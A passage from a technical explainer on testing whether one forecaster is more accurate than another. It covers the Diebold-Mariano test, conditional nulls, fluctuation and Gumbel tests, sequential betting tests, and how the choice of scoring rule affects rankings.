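In the fourth column, the rejection rate was only 5.2 per cent even with 2,000 forecasts, although Giacomini and White's theory implies that it should approach 10 per cent as the number of forecasts grows. The standard error is the likelier cause, though Clark and McCracken suggest that the convergence may just be very slow. A rolling window makes d_t autocorrelated, and in the regression example, with β² = s²/R and a long window, this lowers the long-run variance to two thirds of the ordinary variance. A test that leaves out these autocovariances would reject in 5.8 per cent of cases instead of 10, however many forecasts there are.

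Real but weak information can be almost impossible to detect with this test. Holzmann and Eulert repeated their simulations of two-share portfolios with both models re-estimated from the latest 500 days. In the configuration where the extra information was worth most, lowering the score by 6 per cent with known parameters, a test at the 5 per cent level detected it in 16 per cent of 1,000-day records and 71 per cent of 6,000-day records. Where the information was worth about 0.1 per cent, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 3.5 per cent of 6,000-day records, below its nominal 5 per cent level.

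### Can the conditional null be true?

Giacomini and White's conditional null requires the expected score difference to be zero on every occasion, given what is known beforehand. Under squared error, as under the Brier score, d_t is the product of A_t − B_t and A_t + B_t − 2Y_t, where A_t and B_t are now point forecasts. Both forecasts are known in advance, so if they differ, the conditional mean of d_t is zero only if

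E(Y_t | G_{t−1}) = (A_t + B_t)/2.

The true conditional mean, or the true probability under the Brier score, has to lie exactly halfway between the two forecasts every time. Zhu and Timmermann prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, and they object that it makes little sense for estimated models. The forecasts contain estimation errors, so the outcome would have to depend on those errors.

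They also show that the null must fail if the true conditional mean depends on data older than the estimation window. This rules out the null for many standard models, including those with moving-average terms. Even if the outcome depends on only a few recent values, the null generally fails when the estimation window includes older ones, since these affect the forecasts but not the outcome.

McCracken nevertheless constructed a case where the null holds. A always forecasts zero, and B forecasts the average of the latest R outcomes. Each outcome is half of that average plus new noise, so its conditional mean lies halfway between the two forecasts. This does not contradict Zhu and Timmermann's theorem, because the outcome depends on exactly the R values in B's window. If B used a window of any other length, the null would fail.

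McCracken calls such examples "strange" and gives a further reason to doubt the hypothesis. Suppose Morgan Stanley's inflation forecasts satisfy the conditional null against J.P. Morgan's and also against Goldman Sachs's. The true mean must then be halfway between Morgan Stanley's forecast and J.P. Morgan's, and also halfway between Morgan Stanley's and Goldman Sachs's, so J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs must always issue identical forecasts. Three forecasters can easily be equally accurate on average without any two of them always issuing identical forecasts.

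Even if the conditional null is nearly always false, a test may seldom reject it. In McCracken's simulations, when the forecaster's window differed from the one in the data-generating process, a test at the 5 per cent level usually rejected in well under 25 per cent of records with up to 175 forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts, the rejection rate ranged from about 10 to 80 per cent.

Zhu and Timmermann suggest testing the halfway condition directly, by checking whether the error of the averaged forecast is predictable. They compared a constant forecast of monthly US inflation with an autoregression, both re-estimated over ten-year windows. With the previous error of the averaged forecast as the predictor, their statistic was 4.56 and Giacomini and White's was 1.45. For quarterly output growth, the statistics were 2.27 and 0.24. The results depend on the predictor, since neither test rejected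 its null hypothesis for output growth when the predictor was the previous gap between the two forecasts.

The unconditional null can still hold, as Zhu and Timmermann stress. In the regression example, the expected difference is zero when β² = s²/R, and that can happen without any link between the outcome and the forecasters' errors. But the analyst can no longer assume that one-step differences are uncorrelated under the null. Zhu and Timmermann simulated equally accurate forecasts of an outcome with strongly skewed noise, using a window of 10 observations and 1,000 forecasts. A nominal 5 per cent test rejected in 19 per cent of records when it ignored autocorrelation and in 13 per cent when it used Newey-West standard errors.

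A t-test on the averages of two halves of the record rejected in 5 per cent of cases. But with only two averages, its critical value is 12.7, so it will detect only very clear differences.

### Does the test compare forecasts or models?

Diebold thinks much of this literature started from a misreading. In his words, "DM is a test for comparing forecasts, not models." The test takes the forecasts as given and makes assumptions only about d_t, including that its variance is positive, which rules out identical forecasts. Whether the models are nested, or how they were estimated, has no direct bearing on the test. He concedes that he and Mariano contributed to the confusion by speculating, at the end of their original paper, about comparing models.

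Diebold recommends using all the data at once to compare models. The standard methods include the F-test and the likelihood-ratio test, and information criteria that penalise a model for each parameter. Setting aside the first R observations for estimation wastes some of the evidence they contain.

The Wald formula for the worthless predictor shows how an out-of-sample comparison loses power. If β is not zero, W_{R+n} contains evidence about it from all R + n observations. The out-of-sample comparison subtracts W_R, which removes the evidence from the first R observations and adds noise. The loss of power can be large. With β = 0.2 and s² = 1, a one-sided 5 per cent test of β = 0 on the full sample reaches 80 per cent power with about 155 observations. A DM test with a rolling window of 100 and the correct standard error would need roughly 1,200 forecasts to show that B's method is better.

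The full-sample test can show only that β differs from zero, and a forecaster who has to estimate β might still do better without the predictor. The test also can't be used for surveys, market prices or expert judgement, where the analyst has no model to fit.

In *Comment*, a 2015 reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann defend out-of-sample comparisons as protection against data mining. On average, fitting k worthless predictors lowers the total squared error within the sample by k times the noise variance and raises it by the same amount on fresh data. A larger model therefore has to make up for this added error to win on fresh data.

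They simulated an analyst who tries every model with four predictors from a pool of worthless ones and reports the best. The threshold for significance was the margin of victory that a single model would reach within the sample 5 per cent of the time. With a pool of 25 predictors, the best model reached that margin within the sample more than 70 per cent of the time. On fresh data, the pool had to contain 20 predictors, which make 4,845 different models, before the best one had a 5 per cent chance of reaching it.

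This protection comes from the same downward shift that makes normal critical values too cautious for nested models. Hansen and Timmermann point out that the argument is much weaker if the analyst compensates larger models for their estimation error. Clark and McCracken's lower critical values have that effect, so they add power but reduce protection against a search over many models. The out-of-sample approach also doesn't prevent every kind of search, since an analyst can more than quadruple a 5 per cent rejection rate by trying different dates for the split between estimation and evaluation. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting results from both kinds of test.

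### Adding noise on purpose

An analyst often does not know whether the degenerate case applies. Two models may share some predictors and each have some of their own. If only the shared predictors matter, the forecasts coincide at the true parameters and the normal approximation fails. If the others matter too, the approximation may be fine. The correct critical values therefore depend on whether the unshared predictors matter, which is what the analyst wants to find out.

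Corradi and colleagues deal with this by adding random numbers to the statistic. They draw e_1, …, e_n independently from a standard normal distribution and compute

[√n d̄ + η (e_1 + … + e_n)/√n] / √(σ̂² + η² × average of e_t²),

where η is a small positive number that shrinks slowly as the samples grow. If d_t has a clearly positive long-run variance, the noise hardly matters. In the 100-day rain example, with σ = 0.183, setting η = 0.02 would typically move the z of 2.18 by about 0.1. If the forecasts coincide, the noise dominates both the numerator and the denominator, and their ratio is approximately standard normal. Corradi and colleagues prove that the size approaches the nominal level uniformly, which means that it also does so for models that are close to coinciding without quite doing so.

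Without the added noise, the usual test would reject much too rarely in the degenerate case. The numerator shrinks like 1/√n, but a HAC standard error with bandwidth M shrinks only like √(M/n), so the statistic tends to zero as M grows.

The drawback is that the random draw can determine the result. If the extra predictors are worthless, 5 per cent of researchers who analyse the same data will reject the null purely because of the numbers they drew. Corradi and colleagues mention a more cautious rule, repeating the test with several independent draws and rejecting the null only if every test does. With three draws, the false rejection rate in the degenerate case falls to about 0.01 per cent, but the procedure also loses some power to detect small differences. Corradi and colleagues choose η to balance the two kinds of error, using estimates of how noisy the models' parameters are.

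### Machine-learning forecasts

These results mostly assume models with a fixed number of parameters, whose estimation errors shrink like 1/√R. The errors of many machine-learning methods shrink more slowly. Escanciano and Parra (2024), in *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, give two conditions under which the usual out-of-sample inference remains valid for methods such as the lasso (a regression that shrinks many coefficients to zero) and deep learning. The derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction must have mean zero in the relevant sense, and the method must converge quickly enough.

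The derivative condition plays the role of F = 0 in West's theory. It removes the effect on the average score that is proportional to the estimation error, but leaves an effect proportional to the squared error. With n = R and a typical prediction error of R^(−a), the remaining effect contributes about √R × R^(−2a) to √n d̄, which vanishes as R grows only if a is greater than ¼. Ordinary regression has a = ½, well above this threshold. A flexible method whose error shrinks more slowly than R^(−1/4) falls below it, and its DM statistic could then depend more on how far training had progressed than on which method is better in the long run.

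An analyst who sees only the forecasts can't check either condition. However, Demetrescu and colleagues designed their 2026 test to keep its size even when the analyst doesn't know how the forecasts were made.

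## What if relative accuracy changes, or the data are checked as they arrive?

Suppose B has the rain signal for the first 500 days and A has it for the next 500, and whoever lacks it forecasts 0.5. The mean of d_t is 0.04 in the first half and −0.04 in the second, so it averages zero over the 1,000 days. The two forecasters are equally good on average, but not on any single day. The DM test will almost never reject here, whether the analyst wants to test for equality on average or equality on every day.

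### A changing mean inflates the standard error

The usual variance estimate works with deviations from d̄, which is close to zero in this example. Those deviations are mostly too high in the first half and too low in the second, so neighbouring days look positively correlated even though the days are independent. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, worked out the consequences. Let m_t be the mean of d_t on day t, and V_m the variance of m_t over the record. With Bartlett weights and bandwidth M, the estimate comes to roughly

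σ² + M V_m,

where σ² is the long-run variance of d_t around its own changing mean. Since M grows with the record, the estimate grows without limit, and the probability of rejecting a true null of equal average accuracy tends to zero.

In the example, V_m is 0.04² = 0.0016 and σ² is 0.0336. The square-root rule gives M = 31, which makes the estimate of σ² about 0.082, so the standard error is 56 per cent too large. A nominal 5 per cent test would then reject about 0.2 per cent of the time.

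The remedy is to subtract a local mean from each d_t instead of d̄. The local mean is a weighted average of the differences around day t that gives nearby days the most weight. This changes only the variance estimate, and the numerator is still √n d̄. Harvey and colleagues prove that this restores the standard normal limit, whether or not the mean changes. They simulated 50,000 records of independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean that changes halfway through each record from −a to a. The shift in the rain example is about 0.2 standard deviations. The table shows rejection rates for a two-sided 5 per cent test when the forecasters are equally good on average.

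| Shift a | Usual test, n = 75 | Usual test, n = 300 | Local means, n = 75 | Local means, n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

A test that rejects too rarely also misses real differences. In one design with 75 forecasts, the usual test's power barely rose above 5 per cent however large the average difference became, because the change in the mean grew with the average difference.

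The same thing seems to happen in real data. Harvey and colleagues compared forecasts of UK house prices based on rents with forecasts based on past price growth, over 132 quarters. For forecasts one quarter ahead, scored by absolute error, the one-sided p-value in favour of past growth was 0.211 with the usual test and 0.036 with local means. For forecasts of US output growth five quarters ahead, scored by squared error, the p-value in favour of the Survey of Professional Forecasters over an autoregression fell from 0.065 to 0.008 with local means. In most of the other output comparisons, where the mean changed less, the two tests gave similar results.

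The local means absorb some genuine autocorrelation. With 150 forecasts, the recommended weights follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of only about five periods. When the noise was strongly autocorrelated, the modified test rejected a true null in 8.8 per cent of records of 75 forecasts and 6.5 per cent of records of 300. A rejection also applies only to the dates in the sample, since two forecasters can be equal on average over one period but unequal over a longer one.

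### The fluctuation test

An average over the whole record can't show that B led first and A led later. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed a test in 2010 that can. It slides a window of w days along the record and takes the largest standardised sum:

F = max |d_{j+1} + … + d_{j+w}| / (σ̂√w),

where j runs from 0 to n − w. Its null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero on every date. If w is a fixed share f of the record, F converges under the null to the largest value of

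|W(s + f) − W(s)|/√f

for s between 0 and 1 − f, where W is a Brownian motion. The critical values depend on f and exceed 1.96, because the largest of many sums is often big by chance. For windows of half the record, the two-sided 5 per cent value is about 2.8.

In the 1,000-day example, the first 500 days alone give an expected statistic of √500 × 0.04/0.183 = 4.9, or 3.1 with the inflated variance estimate. The test would usually reject, and a plot of the window averages would show roughly when the lead switched from one forecaster to the other. But a lead that lasts 20 days fills only 4 per cent of a 500-day window, so averaging it with the other 480 days can easily hide it.

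### Windows that are a vanishing share of the record

Demetrescu and colleagues use the same statistic F but let w/n tend to zero as both w and n grow. Their rule of thumb is 0.3n^0.65, rounded down, which gives windows of 9 out of 200 forecasts or 26 out of 1,000. The critical values then have a closed form. Let

ℓ = n/w − 1, a = √(2 log ℓ), b = a + (log log ℓ − log π)/(2a).

Under the null,

P(a(F − b) ≤ x) → exp(−2e^(−x)),

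which is a *Gumbel* distribution, one of the standard limits for the maximum of many random variables. A 5 per cent test rejects if a(F − b) exceeds −log(−½ log 0.95) = 3.66. With 200 forecasts, F has to exceed about 3.95. (The paper prints a minus sign before the fraction in b, where extreme-value theory gives a plus. The fraction is about 0.006 in size here, so the sign hardly matters.)

This limit is easier to understand with windows that do not overlap, because their standardised sums are approximately standard normal and nearly independent. The largest of ℓ such sums grows roughly like √(2 log ℓ), and subtracting b and then multiplying by a gives a Gumbel limit. The factor 2 appears because the extreme sum can favour either forecaster. Overlapping windows change b but not the form of the limit.

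For this argument, the normal approximation must hold in all the windows at once, which an ordinary central limit theorem does not guarantee. Under the mixing and moment conditions on the forecast errors, one can construct a Brownian motion that stays within about n^κ of the running total of d_t/σ, for some κ below ½. The window length w must be large enough that √w is much larger than n^κ. The test also requires stationary forecast errors and an estimate σ̂ that converges slightly faster than consistency alone guarantees.

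The short windows also make estimation noise negligible. West's estimation effect matters when the number of forecasts is large relative to the estimation sample. Suppose estimation moves each forecast by about 1/√n, which is typical when the estimation sample is comparable in size to n. Over the whole record these effects can add up to n/√n = √n, as large as the random variation in the sum. Over one window they add up to at most about w/√n, and dividing by √w leaves √(w/n), which tends to zero. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know how the forecasters estimated their models. Estimation methods that converge more slowly, including some machine-learning methods, need shorter windows.

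Demetrescu and colleagues checked this with 2,500 simulated records per setting. In the first row of the table, the forecasters fit their models by least squares, so estimation does not affect the DM test in large samples. In the other rows, estimation does affect it. All the nulls are true and the nominal size is 5 per cent.

| Estimation method | Initial estimation sample | Forecasts | DM | Fluctuation, 40% windows | Gumbel test |
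|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 200 | 200 | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Lasso and ridge regression | 200 | 200 | 18.2% | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| Instrumental variables | 200 | 200 | 37.3% | 27.4% | 8.8% |
| Instrumental variables | 50 | 300 | 45.2% | 44.7% | 18.9% |

The Gumbel test performs much the best of the three when estimation matters, but the last row hardly justifies calling it "robust". The paper also reports results for McCracken's fixed-window example, which its theory does not cover. With 50 observations for estimation and 500 forecasts, the DM test rejected in 30 per cent of records and the Gumbel test in 2.4 per cent.

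Changing volatility can cause false rejections, because a volatile spell can produce the largest sum even if neither forecaster is better. When the variance of the shocks rose fivefold for the last fifth of 400 forecasts, the fluctuation test with short windows rejected a true null 74 per cent of the time. Dividing each difference by a local estimate of its standard deviation and using the Gumbel critical value lowered this to 4.5 per cent. With only 50 forecasts, the corrected test still rejected a true null 13 per cent of the time.

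The next table gives power for 400 forecasts in the least-squares design, where all three tests are valid in principle.

| When one forecaster is better | DM | Fluctuation, 40% windows | Gumbel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| In the last fifth | 37% | 39% | 37% |
| In the last tenth | 12% | 7% | 24% |
| One in the first tenth, the other in the last | 3% | 8% | 34% |

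A little of the Gumbel test's advantage comes from its actual size, which was 7.9 per cent here. With 100 forecasts and a constant lead, however, it detected the lead in 31 per cent of records, compared with 97 per cent for the DM test.

The Gumbel test also does badly at detecting small leads that last a long time. In the 1,000-day rain example, F would have to exceed 4.08, and with the true σ that would require B to be on the right side of one half on all 26 days of some window. So it would seldom detect the change of lead that the fluctuation test with 500-day windows usually detects.

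Their application compared the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose contributors do not disclose their methods, with no-change and autoregressive forecasts of output, inflation, unemployment and housing starts. It made nearly 1,000 comparisons, using 124 to 227 quarters of data. The DM test and the fluctuation test with long windows mostly found no significant differences. The short-window tests found differences much more often, mainly at short horizons and against the no-change forecast. However, about 50 comparisons would be significant at the 5 per cent level even if every null were true, and allowing for changing volatility made small p-values less common.

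The survey's advantage came largely from recessions and crises, including the COVID pandemic. For unemployment one quarter ahead, its mean squared error was 2.08 lower than an autoregression's, but only 0.08 lower than when the autoregression could use monthly data. This suggests that most of the average advantage came from more recent information, the kind of difference a test for extra information should find.

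### Asking only about the dates that occurred

One can avoid stationarity altogether by changing the target. Let G_{t−1} again be everything known before the outcome, and define

Δ_n = (1/n) Σ E(d_t | G_{t−1}),

the average of the conditional means on the actual dates. Each d_t minus its own conditional mean is a martingale difference, however the weather or the forecasters change. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, use this to prove a normal limit for yes/no events. Write r_t for the true probability given G_{t−1}. Under the Brier score,

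d_t − E(d_t | G_{t−1}) = 2(B_t − A_t)(Y_t − r_t),

so the variance of √n(d̄ − Δ_n) depends on the average

s_n² = (1/n) Σ 4(B_t − A_t)² r_t(1 − r_t).

If s_n converges to a positive constant, then √n(d̄ − Δ_n)/s_n has a standard normal limit, and we don't need to estimate any autocovariances. The r_t are unknown, but r_t(1 − r_t) never exceeds ¼, so s_n² is at most the average squared gap between the two forecasts. In the 100-day rain example, using this bound gives 0.2 instead of 0.183, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.001 to 0.079 instead of from 0.004 to 0.076. Lai and colleagues show how to estimate the variance more closely by grouping events with similar probabilities.

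Changing the target from μ to Δ_n matters most in the examples where the signal moves. When the signal has a 1 per cent chance each day of passing to the other forecaster, the standard error for μ over 10,000 days is 0.0044, most of which reflects uncertainty about who will hold the signal and for how long. The standard error for Δ_n is only 0.0018, because Δ_n takes the actual holders as given. In the two-worlds example, Δ_n is the expected lead in the world that occurred, so a rejection is no longer a mistake. However, Δ_n does not support conclusions about future dates unless the analyst also assumes that they will resemble the dates observed.

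This approach goes back to work by Françoise Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Philip Dawid in 1993, who tested a stronger null hypothesis, that A's probabilities are the true ones. Choose weights ξ_t before each outcome. Under that null and some regularity conditions,

Σ ξ_t(Y_t − A_t) / √(Σ ξ_t² A_t(1 − A_t))

is approximately standard normal. One can let the weights depend on a rival's forecasts, for example ξ_t = B_t − A_t. If B is on the right side of one half on 70 of 100 days, this statistic is 4.0, compared with a DM statistic of 2.18. It is larger because the null is easier to refute. A's probabilities can be wrong in a way that B's forecasts reveal even when the two have equal expected scores.

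### Why repeated checks cause false positives

Everything so far assumes that the analyst fixes n in advance. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that classical tests are valid only for an evaluation period chosen beforehand. If the analyst instead computes the p-value every month as forecasts arrive, and stops once it falls below 0.05, each look is another chance for z to fall outside ±1.96. With independent data and equally spaced looks, the probability of rejecting a true null at least once is 8 per cent for two looks, 14 per cent for five, 19 per cent for ten and 37 per cent for a hundred. It approaches 100 per cent as the number of looks grows.

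If the analyst fixes the final length of the record, they can use the Gumbel test for monitoring, since its critical value already covers every window. The test still relies on a large-sample approximation and needs an estimate of σ at the start, while sequential tests based on betting need neither.

### Betting against the null

Imagine a gambler who starts with one pound and bets every day that B will score better than A. The null is that A is at least as good on every date, E(d_t | G_{t−1}) ≤ 0. Both forecasts are known before the outcome, and so is m_t, now the most by which A could beat B that day. The gambler's wealth after n days is

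E_n = (1 + λd_1/m_1) × … × (1 + λd_n/m_n),

with λ between 0 and 1. No factor can be negative, and under the null each has a conditional mean of at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. *Ville's inequality* then states that the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, let the gambler stop on reaching 20 pounds. Expected wealth is still at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 can't exceed 1/20. An analyst may therefore check daily, stop at any time, and reject at the 5 per cent level if wealth has reached 20.

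Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, developed tests of this type for probability forecasts of yes/no events. The tests are valid in finite samples and require no assumptions about how the data arise. A process like E_n is called an *e-process*, and its value when the analyst stops is an *e-value*. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a conservative p-value.

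In the rain example, m_t is 0.24. Wealth grows fastest with λ = 0.25, which multiplies it by 7/6 when B's forecast is on the right side of one half and by 3/4 when it is not. After 70 hits in 100 days the gambler has 8.7 pounds, equivalent to a p-value of 0.115, whereas the one-sided DM test gave 0.015 for the same data. The gambler needs roughly 200 days to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching 20 pounds, compared with 130 for a DM test of fixed length. But the gambler can stop as soon as wealth reaches 20 pounds, which happens by day 110 about half the time. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because choosing the best λ requires knowing B's hit rate.

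### Better on some date, or better on average?

The gambler's null is the strong null, and rejecting it can be misleading. Choe and Ramdas give an example in which one forecaster is better by 0.1 every Sunday and worse by 1 on every other day. A powerful test of the strong null will eventually reject in favour of that forecaster, even though it is much worse overall.

That rejection may still be useful to someone interested in the forecasters' information. If A's forecasts were ideal given everything in G_{t−1}, including B's forecasts, A would be at least as good as B on every date and the strong null would hold. Rejecting that null shows that A lacked or misused some available information at least once, but it doesn't show which.

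Choe and Ramdas test the weak null, that Δ_n ≤ 0 at every n. Suppose that |d_t| never exceeds c/2, and let V_n be the sum of the squared gaps between each d_t and the average of the earlier ones. For λ between 0 and 1/c they use

E_n = exp{λ(d_1 + … + d_n) − ψ(λ)V_n}, with ψ(λ) = [−log(1 − cλ) − cλ]/c².

The second term offsets the growth that volatility would cause. Subtracting the conditional means from the d_t then leaves a process with no tendency to grow. Under the weak null, those means sum to zero or less, so E_n can't exceed this centered process, and Ville's inequality applies. Averaging E_n over many values of λ removes the need to choose one.

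Inverting the test in both directions gives a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each n, that all contain Δ_n with 95 per cent probability. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds with abrupt changes in the event's probability, these intervals never missed Δ_n, while ordinary 95 per cent intervals missed it at some point far more than 5 per cent of the time. The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider than ordinary ones. With normal noise of known variance, the simplest version is at least 55 per cent wider, even at the sample size for which the analyst tunes it, so it needs about 2.4 times as much data to match the ordinary interval's width.

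With long records, that drawback can be acceptable. Choe and Ramdas compared the website FiveThirtyEight (A) with Las Vegas betting odds (B) on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The 95 per cent interval for B's average lead in Brier score was 0.0006 to 0.0027, and the e-value was 2,979. They also compared statistical corrections to rain forecasts. In Brussels, one method was significantly ahead of another in 2012, but its lead was not significant from late 2012 to late 2015. It became significant again in 2016. In Frankfurt, the same comparison gave strong evidence against the strong null but not against the weak one.

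Because d_t must be bounded, the test of the weak null cannot use the ordinary logarithmic score. Capping the penalty bounds the difference but makes the score improper. For yes/no events, rescaling the difference keeps the score proper but changes what is tested. A third option gives up the finite-sample guarantee. Forecasts more than one period ahead are harder to compare, because several are outstanding at any time and the bets overlap. Valid e-processes for such forecasts exist but are more conservative, and Choe and Ramdas describe finding a more powerful one as an open problem.

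## How much does the choice of scoring rule matter?

Suppose it rains on 10 per cent of days and nobody has a useful signal, so the ideal forecast is always 10 per cent. Forecaster A always gives a 2 per cent chance of rain, and forecaster B always gives 20 per cent. A has the better expected Brier score, but B has the better expected logarithmic score.

| Scoring rule | A's expected score | B's expected score | μ | Expected z over 10,000 days |
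|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0964 | 0.1000 | −0.0036 | −3.3 |
| Logarithmic | 0.4094 | 0.3618 | 0.0476 | 6.3 |

More data will not settle the disagreement, because over 10,000 independent days the DM test would usually reject under both rules, in opposite directions, and both results would be correct. Navas (2026), in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*, credits the econometrician Andrew Patton with showing how easily such reversals arise. They can occur when either forecaster's model is wrong or imperfectly estimated, or when each forecaster knows something the other doesn't.

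### Why proper rules disagree

Imagine someone who takes precautions against rain whenever the forecast probability exceeds a threshold θ. An unnecessary precaution costs this person θ, and being caught unprepared costs 1 − θ. The cost that a forecast leads to is its *elementary score* S_θ. Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, use the fact that other proper scores are weighted sums of these elementary ones:

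S(p, y) = ∫ S_θ(p, y) w(θ) dθ.

The Brier score has w(θ) = 2 at every threshold. The logarithmic score has w(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is largest near 0 and 1.

In the example, the two forecasts lead to different actions only if θ is between 0.02 and 0.2. In that range, A's expected cost minus B's is 0.1 − θ, so B is better for users with low protection costs (θ below 0.1) and A for those with higher costs, whichever score the analyst prefers. Weighting the thresholds equally puts A slightly ahead overall. The logarithmic weight falls from 51 at θ = 0.02 to 11 at 0.1 and 6 at 0.2, which puts B ahead.

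Two scoring rules can rank forecasters differently even if both forecasters are ideal. Suppose it rains on half of all days. On 30 per cent of days A knows for certain whether it will rain, and on the others A knows nothing and says 0.5. B has a signal every day that justifies a forecast of either 0.8 or 0.2. B has the better expected Brier score, 0.160 to A's 0.175, but A has the better expected logarithmic score, 0.485 to B's 0.500.

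### When every rule agrees

If both forecasts are ideal and B has all of A's information, B's expected score is at least as good as A's under every proper rule. Lerch and colleagues cite Robert Nau's 1985 proof that a mixture of the true distribution and another forecast also has an expected score at least as good as that other forecast's under every proper rule. For a yes/no event, if two forecast probabilities are on the same side of the true one, the closer forecast therefore has an expected score at least as good as the other's. The rules could disagree about A and B in the first example only because 2 and 20 per cent are on opposite sides of the true probability, 10 per cent.

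Scoring rules can agree on which forecaster is better even when each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. In an example from Ehm and Krüger, the outcome depends on two independent shocks, and each forecaster sees one. The forecaster who sees the more variable shock forecasts the mean at least as well as the other under every scoring rule suited to means.

Changing what the forecasters report can also remove the disagreement. Suppose the outcome is a set of three or more shares, such as vote shares, and the forecasters report its Fréchet mean, the point with the smallest expected squared distance from the outcome on a certain curved surface. Navas proves that, under regularity conditions, only one score is suitable, apart from changes that don't affect the ranking. The analyst then has to justify using this mean.

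A *Murphy diagram* plots each forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold θ. If one forecaster's curve is on or below the others at every threshold, that forecaster is superior under any strictly proper rule for those forecasts (*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, 2023). Such clear results may be uncommon. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) studies a related comparison based on Lorenz curves and remarks that curves very rarely avoid crossing in practice.

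### Testing every threshold at once

Ehm and Krüger test the null hypothesis that A *dominates* B, meaning that A is at least as good at every threshold. This hypothesis, like Lai and colleagues' target, concerns the average of the conditional expected differences on the dates that occurred. The test has four steps.

1. Compute d_t(θ) = S_θ(A_t, Y_t) − S_θ(B_t, Y_t) for every day and threshold.
2. Add up the daily curves and divide by √n. The test statistic is the area under the positive part of the result, where B does better than A.
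3. Toss a fair coin for each day. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of that day's whole curve. Then recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 1,000. The p-value is the share of these artificial statistics that are at least as large as the real one.

If neither forecaster has an advantage on any day, swapping their names should make no difference, so the coin tosses give a suitable comparison without an estimate of the long-run variance. If the lead moves predictably between the forecasters, the artificial statistics are more variable than they should be, which should make the test reject less often than its nominal level. Anderson's inequality guarantees this for two-sided tests. The dominance test needs a one-sided version of the inequality, which Ehm and Krüger conjectured but did not prove. In their simulations, with 200 forecasts of a mean or 2,000 of a quantile, the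 test's size was close to the nominal level.

They applied it to forecasts of the probability of a US recession one quarter ahead, over 186 quarters from 1968 to 2014. The test rejected the hypothesis that a simple statistical model dominates the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with a p-value of 0.010, or 0.002 when they squared the curve before taking the area. For the opposite hypothesis, that the survey dominates the model, the p-values were about 0.99. The rejection shows that the survey is better at some thresholds. The high p-values are consistent with the survey being at least as good at every threshold, but they do not prove it.

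### Scoring only the extreme days

Scoring forecasts only on the occasions when a flood, crash or recession happened favours forecasters who always predict one, even if those events are what the analyst mainly cares about. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. For example, a forecaster who gives a 100 per cent chance of rain every day will get the best possible score if the analyst ignores the dry days.

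The same thing happens with full distributions. Suppose that S is proper, the outcome has density g, and the analyst multiplies each day's score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. The expected weighted score is

∫ w(y) S(F, y) g(y) dy,

which is a constant times the expected score that F would have if the outcome had a density proportional to w(y)g(y). The forecaster therefore does best by reporting that density instead of g. Scoring only outcomes above a threshold r is the case where w(y) is 1 above r and 0 below it, so it rewards forecasters who put all their probability above r.

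The problem comes from choosing days by their outcomes. Lerch and colleagues note that choosing days by the forecasts is legitimate, and so is choosing them by other information that both forecasters had beforehand.

Weighted proper rules put the weight on thresholds instead of days. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

When w(z) is 1 above r and 0 below, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds above r each day. A forecaster is therefore penalized every time they predict an extreme event that does not happen.

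The *censored logarithmic score*, which Cees Diks, Valentyn Panchenko and Dick van Dijk proposed in 2011, also focuses on outcomes above the threshold r. If the outcome y is above r, the penalty is −log f(y), where f is the forecast density. Otherwise it is −log F(r), which depends only on the total probability the forecast gave to outcomes at or below r.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean that changed every time. Together, the outcomes followed a standard normal distribution. One forecaster knew each mean, another always forecast the standard normal distribution, and an "extremist" knew each mean but added 2.5 to it. Outcomes above 1.64, the top 5 per cent, counted as extreme.

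| Scoring rule | Knows the mean | Standard normal | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all outcomes | 0.46 | 0.57 | 2.05 |
| CRPS, extreme outcomes only | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.575 |
| Log score, all outcomes | 1.22 | 1.42 | 5.90 |
| Log score, extreme outcomes only | 2.30 | 3.03 | 1.88 |
| Censored log score | 0.164 | 0.204 | 2.205 |

The extremist scores better only when the analyst discards the 95 per cent of outcomes that are not extreme, and only when the outcome is hard to predict. When the mean accounted for most of the variation, the forecaster who knew the mean scored better even on the extreme outcomes.

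Lerch and colleagues found similar reversals in forecasts of US output growth from 1985 to mid-2011. For the current quarter, a model with changing coefficients and volatility had a mean CRPS of 0.292, compared with 0.330 for a model that held them constant. In the roughly one-tenth of quarters with growth below 0.1 per cent, the simpler model scored slightly better (0.654 against 0.659). Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, the more flexible model was again better (0.052 against 0.062). When the researchers scored only high-inflation quarters, all four models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter.

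### Which rule gives the most power?

Write a_t and b_t for the densities that A and B forecast. Under the logarithmic score, the sum of the score differences is

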